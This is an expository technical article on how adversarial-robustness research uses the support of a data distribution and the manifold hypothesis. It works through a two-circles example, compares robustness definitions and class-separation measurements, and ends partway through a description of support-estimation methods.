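# Data-manifold assumptions in adversarial robustness: what it means for inputs to come from a distribution with a support set

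## What is the support of a data distribution?

The support of a probability distribution is, roughly, the part of a space where samples from that distribution can occur. The concept comes from measure theory. It matters in research on adversarial robustness, which studies how machine-learning models behave on inputs chosen to make them fail. Many arguments in that field assume that the support of the data distribution, where real inputs such as photographs lie, is only a tiny part of the space of possible inputs, and that a model learns what to do on the support but little about the rest of the space.

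A classifier is a function that takes an input and returns one label from a fixed list. For example, a classifier for CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs, returns one of ten labels, such as "frog" or "airplane". Each picture has 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, so the input is an array of 3,072 numbers. The input space is the set of all inputs the classifier accepts. Here, that is every array of 3,072 numbers between 0 and 1, including arrays that look like television static. The data distribution gives, for each region of the input space, the probability that a randomly drawn picture falls there. Researchers treat the training and test pictures as samples from this distribution.

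An adversarial example is an input chosen to make a classifier err, usually made by slightly changing an input that the classifier labels correctly. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, moved every colour value in a photograph up or down by 0.007, in whichever direction raised the error of the image classifier GoogLeNet. This changed GoogLeNet's label, although the step is invisible and about the smallest that an 8-bit image file can record. With larger steps on CIFAR-10, the same method made another network mislabel 87.15% of the test images, with an average confidence of 96.6% in the wrong labels.

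### The definition, and two circles

The support of a data distribution P is the smallest closed set S with P(S) = 1, where "closed" means that the set includes its boundary. Equivalently, a point x is in the support exactly when every ball around x, however small, has positive probability.

Two circles in the plane illustrate the definition. Both are centred at the origin, one with radius 1 and the other with radius 1.3. Each sample is a point drawn uniformly at random from one of the circles, which is chosen by a fair coin toss, and the point is labelled "inner" or "outer" accordingly. *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (Gilmer, Metz and colleagues, 2018) reports experiments on the same construction in 500 dimensions, with spheres instead of circles. Any two-dimensional plane through the centre of those spheres intersects them in a pair of circles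 like these.

The support is the two circles. The point (1, 0) is in the support because every disc around it, however small, has positive probability. For example, a disc of radius 0.01 covers an arc about 0.02 long on the inner circle, which has circumference 2π. Half of all samples land on that circle, so the disc has probability of about 0.0016. The point (1.15, 0), halfway across the gap, is outside the support because a disc of radius 0.1 around it touches neither circle and has probability zero. The separation, the smallest distance between the supports of the two classes, is 0.3. No amount of data can determine how to label the ring between the circles, because a rule that switches from "inner" to "outer" at radius 1.05 and a rule that switches at 1.25 agree on every sample the source can produce.

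The definition needs the word "closed" because there would otherwise be no smallest set. Deleting a single point from the circles leaves a set that still has probability one. Because the support is closed, it can contain points that the source cannot produce. If a source picks a number uniformly from those strictly between 0 and 1, the support includes both 0 and 1, because every interval around either of them has positive probability.

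### The manifold hypothesis

Nobody can draw the support of a distribution of photographs, so researchers assume a shape for it. The usual assumption, in its simplest form, is that high-dimensional data of interest often lies on an unknown submanifold of dimension d\* inside a space of larger dimension D (Loaiza-Ganem, Ross and colleagues, 2024, in the survey *Deep Generative Models through the Lens of the Manifold Hypothesis*). A submanifold is a smooth curve, surface or higher-dimensional analogue. When the support has this form, or is a union of several such surfaces, people call it the data manifold.

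The intrinsic dimension d\* is the number of independent directions in which a point can move while staying on the manifold. The codimension, D − d\*, is the number of independent directions that lead off it. Each of the two circles has intrinsic dimension 1 and codimension 1. Gilmer's spheres have intrinsic dimension 499 in a 500-dimensional space, so their codimension is also 1, and they are "low-dimensional" only in having one dimension fewer than the space around them. Images are thought to have a much higher codimension. If, for illustration, 30 factors of variation were enough to describe a CIFAR-10 picture, the codimension would be 3,042, and almost every direction away from a photograph would lead off the manifold.

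Two intuitions support the manifold hypothesis. The first is sparsity. Loaiza-Ganem and colleagues imagine drawing arrays uniformly from the input space until a human accepts one as a natural image, which would practically never happen. The second is smoothness: one can always deform a natural image slightly and still have a natural image. Published estimates of the intrinsic dimension of image collections are far below the number of pixels, but they don't show where the manifold lies.

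The single smooth surface is a simplification that researchers relax in several ways. The support may vary in dimension from one part to another, have corners and self-crossings, or consist of separate pieces. Loaiza-Ganem, Ross and colleagues (2022), in *Diagnosing and Fixing Manifold Overfitting in Deep Generative Models*, suggest that one can picture MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, as ten separate components, one per digit. The weakest version of the assumption is only that most of the probability lies near a manifold, not that all data lies exactly on one.

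A distribution that lies exactly on a lower-dimensional surface has no density in the ordinary sense. A density on the plane is a function whose integral over a region gives the region's probability. The two circles together have area zero, so the integral of any such function over them is zero, but the probability of landing on them is one. We can instead use a density per unit of length along the circles. It is 1/(4π), about 0.080, on the inner circle and 1/(5.2π), about 0.061, on the outer one, so each circle has probability one half. Most formulas that use "p(x)" for an image x require the ordinary kind of density, which does not exist if the manifold hypothesis holds exactly.

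### In the support, probable, typical, valid

Writers on robustness often conflate being in the support with having high probability or high density. An input is in the support if every ball around it, however small, has positive probability, so membership is a yes-or-no matter. High probability is a matter of degree, and for continuous data it has to mean high density, since each single point has probability zero. Density also depends on how the data are encoded. A smooth, invertible re-coding of brightness values can reverse which of two images has the higher density, but it cannot move an image into or out of the support.

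High density is a poor guide to what samples look like, as Gilmer's spheres show. The density is uniform within each sphere but differs between them, although Gilmer and colleagues describe it as uniform over the whole support. A coin toss chooses the sphere, so each supplies half of the samples, but in 500 dimensions the outer sphere's surface is larger by a factor of roughly 10<sup>57</sup>, which makes its density lower by the same factor. An input is typical if it lies in a set that contains nearly all samples, and by that standard a point on the outer sphere is as typical as a point on the inner one.

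An input is valid if the task has a right answer for it. This depends on what people want from the classifier, not on how often the input occurs. An experiment by Goodfellow and colleagues shows how validity differs from support, density and typicality. They drew 10,000 arrays of 784 numbers, the size of an MNIST digit, from a standard Gaussian and fed them to digit classifiers. The Gaussian's support is the whole space. Its density is highest at the array of zeros, but nearly all samples lie at a distance between 25 and 31 from that point. The samples are therefore typical of their source, but they are invalid as digits because a human would say that they show no digit. Goodfellow and colleagues call such inputs "rubbish class" inputs. They counted any probability above 0.5 for any digit as an error. One of their networks erred on 98.35% of the arrays, with an average confidence of 92.8%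 in its mistakes.

Being in the support is neither necessary nor sufficient for an input to be valid. If a camera occasionally fires with the lens cap on, black frames are in the support of its distribution, but "frog or airplane?" has no right answer for a black frame. The photograph that Goodfellow and colleagues altered to make GoogLeNet misclassify it still shows what it showed before, so it keeps its right answer even if no camera would ever have recorded exactly those values. In the plane, a point at radius 1.01 is outside the support, and whether it is valid depends on the task. If the labels mean "on this circle", the point has no correct label, but if they mean "nearer to this circle", its label is "inner".

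### Noise and pixels

Modelling choices that make no practical difference can greatly change the support. If we add Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.001 to each coordinate of the two-circle samples, every disc in the plane has positive probability, because a Gaussian density is positive everywhere. The support is then the entire plane, including the gap, even though a sample has less than a one in 10<sup>22</sup> chance of landing more than 0.01 from both circles. The support remains the entire plane however small the noise is, and becomes two curves of zero area only when the noise is exactly zero. With small enough noise, measurements of finite precision could not distinguish the two sources.

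Loaiza-Ganem and colleagues use the same device in a proof. They blur a distribution on a manifold with Gaussian noise and show that, as the noise shrinks, the density grows without limit at each point of the manifold and falls to zero at each point outside the manifold and its edge. Their simplest example has two data points, −1 with probability 0.3 and 1 with probability 0.7. A model made of two narrow spikes at these points, with weights 0.8 and 0.2, gets the probabilities badly wrong, but the density it assigns to both points still grows without limit as the spikes narrow. Training a flexible model for high likelihood can therefore recover the manifold but not the distribution on it. The usual variational autoencoders, which are image generators trained using a bound on likelihood, also assign positive density to every point of the input space, however many hidden variables they have,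 so their support, taken literally, is the whole space.

Digitally stored images of a fixed size form a finite set. An 8-bit file allows 256 levels per colour value, so there are 256<sup>3072</sup> possible CIFAR-10 arrays, about 10<sup>7398</sup>. The support is the set of arrays with positive probability. Each is isolated from its neighbours, so the intrinsic dimension is zero. Smooth surfaces, tangent directions and small balls have no literal meaning on this set, and the manifold is an idealisation of a very fine grid. The grid also sets a minimum size for any perturbation that can be stored. Goodfellow and colleagues reason that a classifier should not respond differently to two inputs if every difference between them is too small for the file to record.

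Real cameras have both noise and rounding. If the sensor noise is Gaussian and the camera then rounds each value to one of the 256 levels, every one of the 10<sup>7398</sup> arrays has positive probability, so the support is again the set of all arrays. A weaker statement holds under all of these choices, which is that nearly all the probability lies close to a small set. Making that statement precise requires a number for "nearly all" and another for "close", and arguments about the data manifold often omit both.

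### Which distribution?

"The data distribution" can mean at least three things. It can mean the source of the training set, which for CIFAR-10 is the procedure people used to collect and shrink the pictures. It can mean the inputs the classifier receives in use. Or it can mean all natural images, which is the hardest meaning to define and the one that philosophical-sounding claims about adversarial examples tend to need. A human judge who accepts or rejects arrays, as in the thought experiment about sparsity, defines a set of images at best. The judge supplies no frequencies, so there is no distribution and therefore no support.

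The first two readings differ most in security. In *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (2017, first appeared in 2013), Biggio, Corona and colleagues point out that ordinary machine learning assumes a stationary distribution, one that does not change over time, whereas a spammer rewrites messages to get past the filter. Once attackers are active, their messages are part of the deployment stream, so their adversarial examples belong to the support of the deployment distribution by definition, wherever they lie relative to the training source. Calling an adversarial example "off the support" only makes sense if the support is that of the training source or some idealised attacker-free source.

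### How the idea entered robustness research

*The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning* (2021) says that two groups, Biggio's and Christian Szegedy's, independently discovered the adversarial fragility of deep networks in 2013. Both groups invoked the data distribution from the start, but for opposite purposes.

Biggio and colleagues treated the support as a concern for the attacker. Their method started from a malicious sample and moved it step by step to lower the classifier's suspicion score, staying within a fixed distance of the start. The path could leave the support, which they described as entering a region where p(x) ≈ 0. Training hardly constrains the score in such a region, so a sample that ended up there might or might not evade detection. They therefore added a term that pulled the sample towards places where legitimate data is dense, which made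 the attack more reliable but required larger changes to the sample. Equating the outside of the support with p(x) ≈ 0 is imprecise, because a region of very low density can lie wholly inside the support.

In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) suggested that misclassified inputs form low-probability "pockets", so improbable that a test set never contains one, yet "dense (much like the rational numbers)", so that one lies close to every test image. Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, illustrate the analogy with a toy classifier that separates positive from negative numbers and is correct on every irrational number but wrong on every rational one. A number drawn at random from the line is irrational with probability one, so the test error is zero, yet there are errors arbitrarily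 close to each test number. If the data has a positive density along the line, all of these errors are in the support by the formal definition, because every interval around a rational number has positive probability. The analogy therefore gives no reason to place the errors outside the support, even though their total probability is zero.

The explanation based on pockets did not last long. Goodfellow and colleagues followed a single direction away from a test digit and found wrong answers over one long unbroken stretch, whereas the analogy with the rationals predicts isolated points. They concluded that their models behave reasonably only on "a very thin manifold encompassing the training data". Tanay and Griffin objected that the toy classifier did not explain why a network would learn such a strange rule. They proposed that the training and test data extend only along a submanifold of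 image space, and that the boundary between two classes extends beyond the submanifold and can run very close to it. This made the geometry of the support central to the explanation.

In *Understanding Adversarial Robustness Against On-manifold Adversarial Examples*, Xiao, Yang and colleagues (2022) use the name "off-manifold assumption" for the view that clean data lies on a low-dimensional manifold and adversarial examples lie close to it but off it. They credit the assumption to Szegedy's 2013 paper, which is questionable because Tanay and Griffin describe the same paper's pockets as lying in the manifold. They treat the support as the image of a low-dimensional space under some unknown map, and so assume from the start that the data is low-dimensional. But they dispute the off-manifold assumption, citing attacks that try to stay on an approximate manifold.

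## What does a robustness claim say about inputs on, near and far from the support?

People who disagree about where adversarial examples lie often mean different things by "robust". A claim of accuracy or robustness may cover the inputs the source tends to produce, the whole support, the space just around it, or every input the classifier accepts. Five such claims are common. In the formulas below, P is the data distribution and S its support, f(x) is the classifier's label for the input x, c(x) is the right answer, and d is a distance on the input space. The perturbation ball of x contains all points within distance ε of x.

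| Claim | Formula |
|---|---|
| Low error | Pr[f(x) ≠ c(x)] ≤ α, for x drawn from P |
| Correct on the support | f(x) = c(x) for every x in S |
| Robust accuracy | Pr[f(x′) = c(x) for every x′ with d(x, x′) ≤ ε] ≥ 1 − β, for x drawn from P |
| Correct in the tube | f(x′) = c(x) for every x in S and every x′ with d(x, x′) ≤ ε |
| Global robustness | for all inputs x₁ and x₂ with d(x₁, x₂) ≤ ε, either f(x₁) = f(x₂) or f abstains on at least one of them |

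Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, call robust accuracy "astuteness". Khoury and Hadfield-Menell (2018), in *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples*, require a classifier to be correct throughout the tube, the set of all points within ε of the support. Their attacker may start from any point of the data manifold, whereas under robust accuracy the attacker perturbs whatever input arrives. *Adversarial Training with Voronoi Constraints* (2019) keeps the stricter tube requirement.

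A classifier that is correct everywhere in the tube is also correct on the support (take x′ = x) and has a robust accuracy of 100%. A classifier that is correct on the support has zero error, and one with a robust accuracy of 1 − β has an error of at most β.

The two circles from the previous section, with radii 1 and 1.3, show that most of the reverse implications fail. A rule that switches from "inner" to "outer" at radius 1.05 is correct on the whole support, but with ε = 0.1 the disc around every inner point reaches radius 1.1, so robust accuracy is only 50%. A rule that switches at 1.15 is correct throughout the tube. If we change that rule to label the single point (1, 0) "outer", its error is still zero, because one point has probability zero, but it is no longer correct on the whole support. Robust accuracy falls to 98.4%, because the 1.6% of samples within 0.1 of (1, 0) now have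 an error in their discs.

Conversely, if robust accuracy is exactly 100% and the classes are some positive distance apart, the classifier is correct in every tube of radius smaller than ε around the support. Samples whose ε-balls are classified correctly lie arbitrarily close to every point of the support, so their balls together cover every point less than ε from it. At 99.9% the argument no longer works, because the failing 0.1% of samples could be anywhere in the support.

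Global robustness is a different kind of claim because its definition doesn't refer to the correct label. A classifier that labels every input "frog" is globally robust. *Globally-Robust Neural Networks* (2021) introduced the option to abstain. Without it, only a constant classifier could meet the definition, because any classifier that uses two labels has a boundary between them, with points on either side that are less than ε apart. If a globally robust classifier is also correct on the support, every point in the tube gets either the correct label or an abstention.

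### The right answer off the support

The other four formulas all use c(x), and the data determine c only on the support. For a point in the support, we can take the share of samples labelled "inner" in a small ball around it and let the ball shrink. In the gap between the circles, small discs contain no samples, so the share is zero divided by zero and the conditional probability of a label is undefined. (For the same reason, the definition of an on-manifold adversarial example by Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018), in *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, which requires the original label to remain the most probable one, has a meaning only on the support.)

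A claim about points beside the support therefore needs a convention for the right answer. Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, sort the literature by what each definition compares with f(x′), the label of the perturbed input:

- Under the prediction-change convention, x′ is an adversarial example if f(x′) ≠ f(x). This needs no right answers.
- Under the corrupted-instance convention, the condition is f(x′) ≠ c(x). This needs right answers only for sampled inputs, so a labelled test set is enough. The formulas above for robust accuracy and the tube use it.
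- Under the error-region convention, the condition is f(x′) ≠ c(x′). This needs a right answer at x′ itself, which P does not supply if x′ is off the support.

The conventions agree if the classifier is correct on the original inputs and small perturbations never change the right answer. If perturbations can change the right answer, the conventions can disagree even about a perfect classifier. Suppose the right answer at every point in the plane is the nearer circle, f follows this rule exactly, and ε = 0.2. An attacker can move (1, 0) to (1.2, 0), where f answers "outer". This attack succeeds under the other two conventions, but no attack on f can succeed under the error-region convention, because f is correct everywhere.

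Diochnos and colleagues measure the disagreement in a setting where every input has a correct label. Their inputs are strings of n bits drawn uniformly, so the support is the whole input space, and the correct label is "yes" when all the bits on some list equal 1. Suppose the true list has 2 bits and the learned list has 50, including those 2. About 25 of the 50 bits are 0 in a random string, so an attacker has to flip about 25 bits to change the learned rule's output. But setting both true bits to 1 takes only one flip on average, and the correct label is then "yes" while the learned rule still outputs "no". This rule looks very robust under the prediction-change and corrupted-instance conventions but is fragile under the error-region convention. A classic learning algorithm called FIND-S often produces rules like this one.

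On this evidence, Diochnos and colleagues recommend the error-region convention as the default. This is easy to accept for bit strings with a known rule, but for photographs someone has to define c off the support. In practice, researchers either ask people or assume that c(x′) = c(x). *Consistent Non-Parametric Methods for Maximizing Robustness* (2021) instead avoids fixing one radius for all inputs. Its target classifier has the best achievable accuracy and, subject to that, locally maximal robustness.

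### Separation, and how to measure it

The corrupted-instance convention is inconsistent when the balls around inputs of two classes overlap, because a point in both balls would need both labels. A classifier can therefore be correct throughout the tube only if the separation between classes exceeds 2ε.

Yang and colleagues prove that enough separation is also sufficient for an accurate and robust classifier to exist. They call a distribution r-separated if the supports of different classes are at least 2r apart, and they give each input the label of the nearest class support. An input x of class y is at distance 0 from its own class and at least 2r from any other. Moving x by at most r changes each of these distances by at most r. The new point is therefore at most r from class y and at least r from every other class, so its label is still y, except for possible ties at exactly r. For the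 two circles, r is 0.15 and this gives the rule that switches at 1.15.

The construction uses the class supports themselves, so it shows that a robust classifier exists without showing how to learn one. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) proves that this gap can be large, using a family of distributions that each have a classifier with 100% robust accuracy. A simple learner reaches 100% test accuracy on all of them, yet every learner averages less than 51% robust accuracy over the family. In each distribution, the sign of one coordinate determines the label, and learners can use it. The signs of other coordinates, which small perturbations cannot flip, also determine the label, but through a function that differs between distributions.

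Yang and colleagues tested whether real images are separated by measuring distances in four data sets: MNIST, CIFAR-10, SVHN (photographed house numbers) and Restricted ImageNet (photographs from some ImageNet classes). They used the ℓ∞ distance, the largest difference in any single pixel value. For every training and test image, they found the nearest training image with a different label. The last column below divides half the smallest training distance by ε, because the theorem requires half the separation to be at least ε.

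| Data set | Usual ε | Smallest distance, training to training | Smallest distance, test to training | Half the training distance ÷ ε |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.737 | 0.812 | 3.7 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.212 | 0.220 | 3.4 |
| SVHN | 0.031 | 0.094 | 0.110 | 1.5 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.180 | 0.224 | 18 |

These numbers are measured on samples. The sampled images of each class are a subset of that class's support, so the closest sampled pair is at least as far apart as the supports are, and more data can lower that distance but not raise it. In high dimensions, the sample distance can greatly overstate the separation. For example, two concentric spheres with radii 1 and 1.3 in 500 dimensions are 0.3 apart. If we draw 50,000 random points from each, the closest of the 2.5 billion pairs will typically be about 1.4 apart, because random directions in so many dimensions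 are nearly perpendicular.

Yang and colleagues cleaned the data first. SVHN contained a duplicate image with conflicting labels and one very noisy image, and they removed three of its 73,257 examples before measuring a separation of 0.094. Restricted ImageNet had three pairs of duplicates and two very noisy images. Removing a few mislabelled images is sensible for studying the task, but the source did produce them. Two identical images with different labels are at distance zero, so the labelled source is not separated at all.

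They acknowledge that their results on samples "do not imply perfect *distributional* accuracy and robustness", and they suggest that any close pairs of different classes are too rare to turn up in test sets. That reading is reasonable, but it supports expecting high robust accuracy, not correctness throughout the tube. *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (2021) drops this caveat and states the measurement as a property of "real-world image datasets" in general, claiming that any two data points with different true labels are at least 2r apart. It also gives r as three to seven times ε. In the original, that range compares ε with the full distance between classes, which corresponds to 2r, so the margin r is half as large as the 2021 paper states.

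Separation is also very sensitive to noise. The Gaussian noise from the previous section (standard deviation 0.001) gives both classes the same support, so the separation of the two circles drops from 0.3 to zero, and no classifier can be correct everywhere on the support, let alone in the tube. But the robust accuracy of the rule that switches at 1.15 hardly changes, since with ε = 0.1 a sample fails only if the noise moves it about 50 standard deviations towards the other circle.

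### Small changes that alter the right answer

People can recognise images that are not in a data set. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) imagines a human judge who gives every possible array either a label or a "garbage" verdict, and takes the support to be only part of the set of arrays that get a label. With such a judge, a classifier can fail near a correctly labelled input by being too sensitive and changing its label when the right answer stays the same, or by being too invariant and keeping its label when the right answer has changed.

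They looked for the second kind of failure on MNIST. Their algorithm started from a test digit, found the nearest training image of another class, allowing for small rotations and shifts, and made the digit look more like that image while staying within a fixed distance of the original. They also made some examples by hand. An attempt counted as a success if at least 70% of the human labellers agreed on a new digit. With ℓ∞ changes of up to 0.3, 21% of the algorithm's attempts and 26% of the handmade ones succeeded. At 0.4, the figures were 37% and 88%.

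Tramèr and colleagues then tested a classifier with a mathematical guarantee that, for 87% of the MNIST test digits, no change of up to 0.4 could move its answer away from the test label. The classifier agreed with the human labellers on 60% of the digits altered automatically and 12% of those altered by hand. The guarantee was sound, but it was defined with the original label as correct throughout the ball, and people saw a different digit in some of the images there. The classifier succeeded on these images under the corrupted-instance convention but failed under the error-region convention.

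In Yang's measurement of MNIST, the closest training images with different labels are 0.737 apart, so balls of radius 0.3 around them do not overlap. However, in a fifth to a quarter of Tramèr's MNIST cases, people changed their answer within 0.3 of the original image. The recognisable digits in between are missing from the data set and may or may not be in the support, so the distance between classes in a data set is a poor guide to the distance between classes of valid inputs. At radius 0.4, requiring a constant label within each ball is contradictory even for the data set, because the balls around the two closest differently labelled training images overlap.

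A better choice of ε would not fully solve the problem, because pixel changes of the same size can matter a great deal or not at all. Tramèr and colleagues show two altered versions of a goldfinch photograph, with changes of equal size in the ℓ2 norm (straight-line distance). In one, a pineapple replaces the bird. The other has random noise added but still shows a goldfinch. A distance that tracked meaning perfectly would put every image closer to all images of its own class than to any image of another. They prove that constructing such a distance is as hard as solving the classification task, because one could use it to classify any image by comparison with labelled examples. Their measurements cover only MNIST, because no other vision task had classifiers that were robust at more than negligible radii. They expect the trade-off to appear on other tasks once such classifiers exist.

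### What the geometry of a manifold adds

Khoury and Hadfield-Menell assume that each class lies on its own low-dimensional manifold and ask how many training points a learner needs to be correct in the tube. They define the decision axis as the set of points that are equally close to two class manifolds and closer to no other part of the data. For the two circles, it is the circle of radius 1.15. The reach is the smallest distance from the data manifold to the decision axis. It equals half the separation, so here it is 0.15. For any ε below the reach, a classifier whose boundary is the decision axis is correct in the whole tube.

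The decision axis depends on how we measure distance. For concentric spheres, Khoury and Hadfield-Menell prove that the ℓ∞ decision axis comes very close to the inner sphere in ℓ2 distance, and gets closer as the dimension grows. With radii 1 and 1.3 in 500 dimensions, their formula puts it within 0.033 of the inner sphere, while the ℓ2 axis is 0.15 away. A boundary that is ideal against ℓ∞ attacks is therefore weak against ℓ2 attacks. They use this to explain why a well-known MNIST classifier, trained to resist ℓ∞ attacks, was only 35% accurate under ℓ2 attacks, which other researchers had attributed to overfitting. The theorem makes their explanation plausible, but it is about spheres, and nobody knows where the decision axis of MNIST is.

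Their sampling results use a δ-cover, a finite set of training points such that every point of the manifold is within δ of one of them. They compare two learners. The first is a nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives each input the label of the closest training point. The second is an idealised version of adversarial training (training on adversarial examples). It is correct in a ball of radius equal to the reach around every training point, and may assign any label elsewhere.

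A point q in the tube of some class is within ε of that class's manifold, and hence within ε + δ of a training point of the same class. It is at least 2 × reach − ε from any other class, so the nearest-neighbour classifier is correct if δ ≤ 2(reach − ε). The ball-based learner is correct only if q falls inside one of its balls, which requires δ ≤ reach − ε. For the two circles with ε = 0.1, these limits on δ are 0.1 and 0.05, and evenly spaced covers need 73 and 145 training points respectively.

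On a curve, the ball-based learner needs only twice as many training points as nearest neighbours, but this factor grows exponentially with the intrinsic dimension k. For two flat, parallel k-dimensional sheets, Khoury and Hadfield-Menell show that it is at least 2<sup>k/2</sup>, or about 33,000 when k = 30. Nearest neighbours is still not a practical defence, because the number of training points it needs also grows exponentially with k. The result also assumes that each input's label is certain. *Analyzing the Robustness of Nearest Neighbors to Adversarial Examples* (2017) shows that where labels are partly random, the robustness of the rule that uses only the closest training point falls to zero as the sample grows.

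Khoury and Hadfield-Menell also bound the share of the tube that balls around training points can fill. For n balls of radius ε around points on a k-dimensional manifold M in d dimensions, the share is at most

π<sup>k/2</sup> · Γ((d − k)/2 + 1) / Γ(d/2 + 1) · nε<sup>k</sup> / vol(M),

where Γ extends the factorial to fractions and vol(M) is the k-dimensional volume of M. The numerator of the argument is the total volume of n balls, as if none overlapped. The denominator is a lower bound on the volume of the tube, which they get by placing a ball of dimension d − k and radius ε at right angles to the manifold at each of its points.

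For a unit square in 3,072 dimensions, the size of a CIFAR-10 array, k is 2, the area is 1, and the bound simplifies to 2πnε²/d. With ε = 0.1, a grid with a spacing of 0.141 has a point within 0.1 of every point of the square. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell's count gives 50 points for this grid, although a square grid with whole rows needs 8 × 8 = 64. The balls around 50 points cover the square but fill at most 0.10% of the tube (0.13% for 64). Filling the tube would take at least about 49,000 balls.

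The reason is that nearly all of the tube's volume lies close to its outer edge. There are 3,070 directions at right angles to the square, and in a ball of that many dimensions more than half of the volume lies in the outermost 0.03% of the radius. A typical point of the tube is therefore almost 0.1 from the square. It is within 0.1 of a training point only if the nearest point on the square is within about 0.002 of that training point.

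Khoury and Hadfield-Menell conclude that balls around the training set are a poor model of the tube, and that high accuracy in the balls does not imply high accuracy in the tube. They are right that there is no guarantee, but a classifier can still be correct in the 99.9% of the tube that the balls leave unfilled. For example, if the second class is a parallel square 0.3 away with its own grid, the reach is 0.15, a δ of 0.1 meets the nearest-neighbour condition, and the nearest-neighbour classifier is correct in both tubes with the same few training points. Accuracy in the tube depends more on how a classifier behaves between its training points than on the volume of the balls.

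Being correct in the tube also requires a more complicated boundary. Many neural networks are piecewise linear, so in the plane their decision boundaries consist of straight segments. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell use concentric circles to argue that such networks need more parameters as the gap between the circles narrows. In the running example, a polygon that fits between radii 1 and 1.3 needs at least five sides. To be correct in the tube with ε = 0.1, the polygon must fit between radii 1.1 and 1.2, which requires at least eight sides.

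### What a test sample can establish

Much of this geometry is unnecessary if we only want to know robust accuracy, which is the probability that the classifier is correct throughout the ball around an input drawn from P. The share of successes in a fresh random sample estimates that probability, whatever shape the support has. If 10,000 fresh inputs produce no failures, the true failure rate is below about 0.03% at 95% confidence, because with a higher rate the chance of seeing no failures would be less than 5%.

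The inputs must come from the distribution of interest and must not have been used to build or select the classifier, and the tester must check each ball completely. An attack is not a complete check because, as *Certifiers Make Neural Networks Vulnerable to Availability Attacks* (2021) points out, attacks can show the presence of adversarial examples but never their absence. If an attack finds nothing in 10,000 balls, the 0.03% bounds only the rate at which that attack would succeed. A complete check needs a certificate, a proof that the label is constant throughout the ball. Exact certification is NP-complete, so no efficient general method is known, and practical certifiers therefore reject some balls that contain no adversarial example. Counting every rejected ball as a failure gives a valid but pessimistic bound.

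Some general theories nevertheless assume a manifold. In *A Measure-Geometric Theory of Robustness in Machine Learning*, Huang (2026) describes a loss of robustness as an "escape" across the decision boundary. An input's escape energy is the smallest perturbation that takes it to the boundary, and Huang studies how the share of inputs with an escape energy below a given level grows as that level rises. We can estimate this share from a test sample for any distribution. But Huang assumes throughout that the inputs lie on a compact, smooth manifold and that the distribution has a density on it, and the theory's laws for how the share grows depend on that assumption.

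Conclusions about the worst point require an assumption about the support. If a classifier errs at a point z, then the ε-ball around every sample within ε of z contains that error. A failure rate below 0.03% therefore rules out errors at any z whose ε-ball has a probability above 0.03%. For uniform samples from the unit square with ε = 0.1, this excludes errors up to a distance of 0.0995 from the square, except near its edges. It does so even though the region within 0.0995 of the square has less than a millionth of the volume of the region within 0.1. If the inputs instead fill a 30-dimensional unit cube, a ball of radius 0.1 has a probability of at most about 2 × 10<sup>−35</sup>, so 10,000 flawless tests cannot exclude an error at any particular point, even in the cube itself.

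## Why is the support unknown in practice?

Researchers have only a finite sample from a distribution of photographs or texts. Each sampled picture lies in the support with probability one, but researchers can never conclude from a sample that some other array of pixels lies outside the support.

Suppose one source produces ordinary photographs, and a second does the same except that each draw has a one-in-a-million chance of being an array chosen uniformly from the whole input space. The second source's support is then the whole input space. Yet 50,000 draws from it, the size of the CIFAR-10 training set, have a 95% chance of including none of these uniform arrays, in which case nothing in the data distinguishes the two sources.

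Samples do let us draw conclusions about probability, as they did about failure rates in the previous section. If 10,000 fresh inputs all land in a region that we fixed in advance, we can say with 95% confidence that the region holds at least 99.97% of the probability. But the whole input space would also pass this check. To find a small region that passes, we have to assume something about its shape.

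### Drawing a boundary around the sample

*Detection of Abnormal Behavior Via Nonparametric Estimation of the Support* (Devroye and Wise, 1980) gives a simple method that estimates the support as the union of the balls of radius ε around the n samples. A new input counts as abnormal if it falls outside all of the balls.

The radius must be large enough to close the gaps between neighbouring samples but small enough to keep separate pieces apart. For the two circles with radii 1 and 1.3, 100 samples per circle are usually too few for any radius to do both. The largest gap on the outer circle averages 0.42, so the balls around its samples join into a ring only at a radius of about 0.21, whereas balls on different circles start to overlap at about 0.15. With 1,000 samples per circle, a radius of 0.05 typically gives two separate rings. The estimate is still too large, because each ring is about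 0.1 wide and the circles have no width.

The estimate converges to the support as the number of samples n grows, if the radius shrinks slowly enough. According to *Boundary Estimation from Point Clouds* (2021), in d dimensions the radius must shrink more slowly than n<sup>−1/d</sup>. In 20 dimensions, halving the radius therefore takes more than a million times as many samples.

Guaranteeing a rate of convergence requires further assumptions. *Rate of convergence for geometric inference based on the empirical Christoffel function* (2019) cites a rate of (log n / n)<sup>1/p</sup> in p-dimensional space. The rate holds if the density stays above some positive value on the support and a ball of fixed radius can roll along both sides of the boundary, which excludes sharp corners. It applies to the Hausdorff distance between the estimate and the support, which is the largest distance from a point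 of either set to the nearest point of the other. *Optimal rates of convergence for persistence diagrams in Topological Data Analysis* (2013) points out that the balls do no better than the samples alone by this measure.

Many such results also assume "standardness", which means that every small ball centred on a point of the support contains a minimum amount of probability for its size. Convergence rates depend on the constant that sets this minimum, and *On standardness and the non-estimability of certain functionals of a set* (2023) warns that choosing it too low slows convergence. Even an estimate that converges to the support can get its shape wrong. *Estimation of surface area* (2020) notes that the number of times a straight line crosses the boundary of the balls used in the estimate does not, in general, converge to the number of times it crosses the true boundary.

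The one-class support vector machine of Schölkopf, Platt and colleagues (2001), in *Estimating the Support of a High-Dimensional Distribution*, replaces the balls with a smoother boundary. It works as follows:

1. Choose a kernel k(x, x′), which measures similarity. A Gaussian kernel equals 1 for identical inputs and falls towards 0 with distance.
2. Choose ν, the largest share of training points that may fall outside the region.
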